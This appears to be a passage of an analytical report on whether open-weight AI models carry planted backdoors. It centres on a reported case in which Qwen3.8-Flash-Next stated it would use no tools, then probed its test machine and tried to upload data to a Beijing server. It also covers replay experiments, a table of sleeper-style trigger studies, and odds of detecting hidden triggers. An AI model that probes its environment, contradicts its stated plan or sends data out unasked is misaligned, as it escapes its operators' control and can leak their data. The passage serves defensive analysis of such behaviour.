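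### The upload to Beijing

Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, published on October 26, 2026, describes an incident with Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, had asked the model to write a rule for detecting malware downloads, an exercise from a Microsoft benchmark. The model wrote in its visible reasoning that it would use no tools. According to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere* (2026), the model then listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer programs were available, read the network settings and tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud address in Beijing. The upload failed because the test machine had no internet connection.

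Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* that people had downloaded the model more than three million times since its release in August, and that Alibaba had not commented by October 27. Cohere put the rate of such behaviour at fewer than one in 100,000 actions. A service handling 10 million actions a week could still see as many as 100 attempts, according to Reuters' *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026).

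When Cohere reran the same prompt from the beginning, the model wrote a normal detection rule. Cohere then looked for the cause by typing the start of a network command and letting the model finish it. At one step, this raised the share of answers containing a web address from 4 to 92 percent. Critics objected that the method pushed the model towards the behaviour, and Cohere replied that the original attempt had happened without it. Cohere published its records, and one early sceptic who read them found strong evidence that Qwen can invent suspicious addresses, but no evidence that Alibaba had planted a backdoor.

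The security company Check Point ran its own test, published three days later as *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). It replayed the recorded command 64 times, starting just before the model chose a destination. According to Wes (2026), in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*, the model named 52 different hosts, some of them invalid or apparently on the local network. No single host could have appeared in more than 13 replays, or about 20 percent, because each of the other 51 appeared at least once. A payload meant to send data to its planter should nearly always choose an address the planter controls.

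Check Point also found that swapping the order of two file-transfer programs in an earlier command changed how often the model went on to use the network. Sensitivity to such a trivial detail looks more like erratic agent behavior than a trigger chosen by a developer. But the replays begin after the model has started to use a tool, so they can't show how often it does so unasked, or why. Wes concludes that the evidence supports "an unsafe action attempt, not a proven backdoor".

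The most likely explanation is that the model learned this behavior in training. Developers train agents on thousands of simulated tasks, and if those simulations regularly saved files to Alibaba's cloud, the model could have learned to save files there by default. Сизов (2026), in *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади*, reports this explanation, citing the news site TechCrunch. Cohere's co-founder Ivan Zhang said his company's models had picked up strange behaviors in the same way.

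A planted trigger remains possible. A test string could check for a connection before anything valuable is sent, and the trigger could have been something in the model's earlier steps that the second run didn't repeat. But a payload whose destination is usually made up would be of little use to whoever planted it.

Cohere competes with Qwen and sells its own models to governments. It is also buying AISLE, the company that published Mada's experiment with the Linux kernel. Check Point sells protection for AI agents, so it too benefits from public concern about them, although its findings made the incident look less sinister.

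### Telling planting from accident

The code studies look very different from experiments in which researchers planted a trigger. The table shows how often the unwanted output appeared with and without the relevant condition.

| Case | Without the condition | With the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Planted: Mada's Linux kernel trigger | 0% | 100% |
| Planted: the date trigger in *Sleeper Cell* | 0.7% | 99.6% |
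| Planted: failing to check input, in *Poison with Style* | 5.8% | 90.9% |
| Unexplained: CrowdStrike, code for Tibet | 19% | 27.2% |
| Unexplained: Luria, US contractor compared with Chinese contractor | 59% | 70% |

Only the first three rows show the sharp switch expected of a planted trigger. This sign isn't conclusive, because Dubiński and colleagues produced some fairly sharp conditions by accident, and a planter might accept a small effect because it is easy to deny. But a small effect is also less useful to the planter. In Hirundo's test, the difference between customers accounted for only 11 exploitable apps in every 100 for the US contractor, and a Chinese agency using this method would also leave most of its own contractors' apps open to attack.

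In one of R1's answers for a Tibetan bank, CrowdStrike found passwords or keys written directly into the code, unsafe handling of user data, and invalid PHP. This mix of flaws suggests generally poor work. Someone who planted a trigger to break into systems would want a flaw they could recognise and exploit, in a program that otherwise worked. If the same unusual weakness appeared in hundreds of different programs, always under the same condition, an accident would be much harder to believe.

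Finding a condition that censorship can't explain would also help. A Chinese developer would train a model to avoid Tibet and Falun Gong, but a Chinese intelligence agency might also want to spy on the groups involved, so censorship and a planted trigger predict the same result. An American power company is a plausible target with no obvious link to censorship. If a model wrote worse code for one named power company than for its competitors, and kept doing so when testers reworded the prompt, political training would be a poor explanation. Booz Allen included a US power-grid operator among its customers, but its headline comparison was for a federal agency.

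Saved copies of the model from different stages of training could also provide evidence, though developers seldom publish them. If the behaviour appeared with the political training and disappeared when that training was undone, it was probably a side effect. Planting would be more likely if a small change to the weights controlled the behaviour and nothing else.

Even finding a flaw that consistently appears under a precise condition would not show who was responsible. A supplier or an outsider could have poisoned the training data without the developer's knowledge. Proof that the developer was responsible would probably have to come from the training data, internal messages or a member of staff.

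### How much an empty record is worth

Suppose that m released models contain planted triggers, and that each has an independent chance c of public discovery by now. The chance that nobody has found any of them is

(1 − c)^m.

If there were five such models, the chance of there being no documented case would be only 3 percent if c were 50 percent, but 90 percent if c were 2 percent. The lower value is plausible for a careful developer. For example, c would be 2 percent if researchers had seriously searched one major release in five and their methods caught one well-hidden trigger in ten (both figures are invented). The lack of a documented case is therefore good evidence that developers have not been planting triggers carelessly in many models, but weak evidence against a few models containing well-hidden ones.

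The three code studies also covered only a handful of Chinese models, and each could detect only a response to customers or topics that the testers had thought of. They would have missed a trigger keyed to one bank's system prompt or to a future date.

A conspicuous payload would be harder to keep secret. Cohere noticed the attempted upload about two months after the model's release, even though fewer than one in 100,000 actions showed such behaviour. Within days, other people were examining the records and replaying the command. If a popular model were regularly sending data to strange servers, someone would probably have noticed. Insecure code is harder to interpret, and a year after CrowdStrike published its results, they still have no agreed explanation.

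A security company that proved a model had a planted trigger would get a lot of publicity, so it would have little reason to keep the proof to itself. CrowdStrike, Booz Allen and Cohere all stopped short of claiming to have found one, which makes it less likely that their data contains a clear case. An intelligence agency might keep a discovery secret, because announcing it would tell the planter that the trigger no longer worked and might reveal how the agency found it. Searches that find nothing attract little attention, so there is no reliable count of how many models people have examined.
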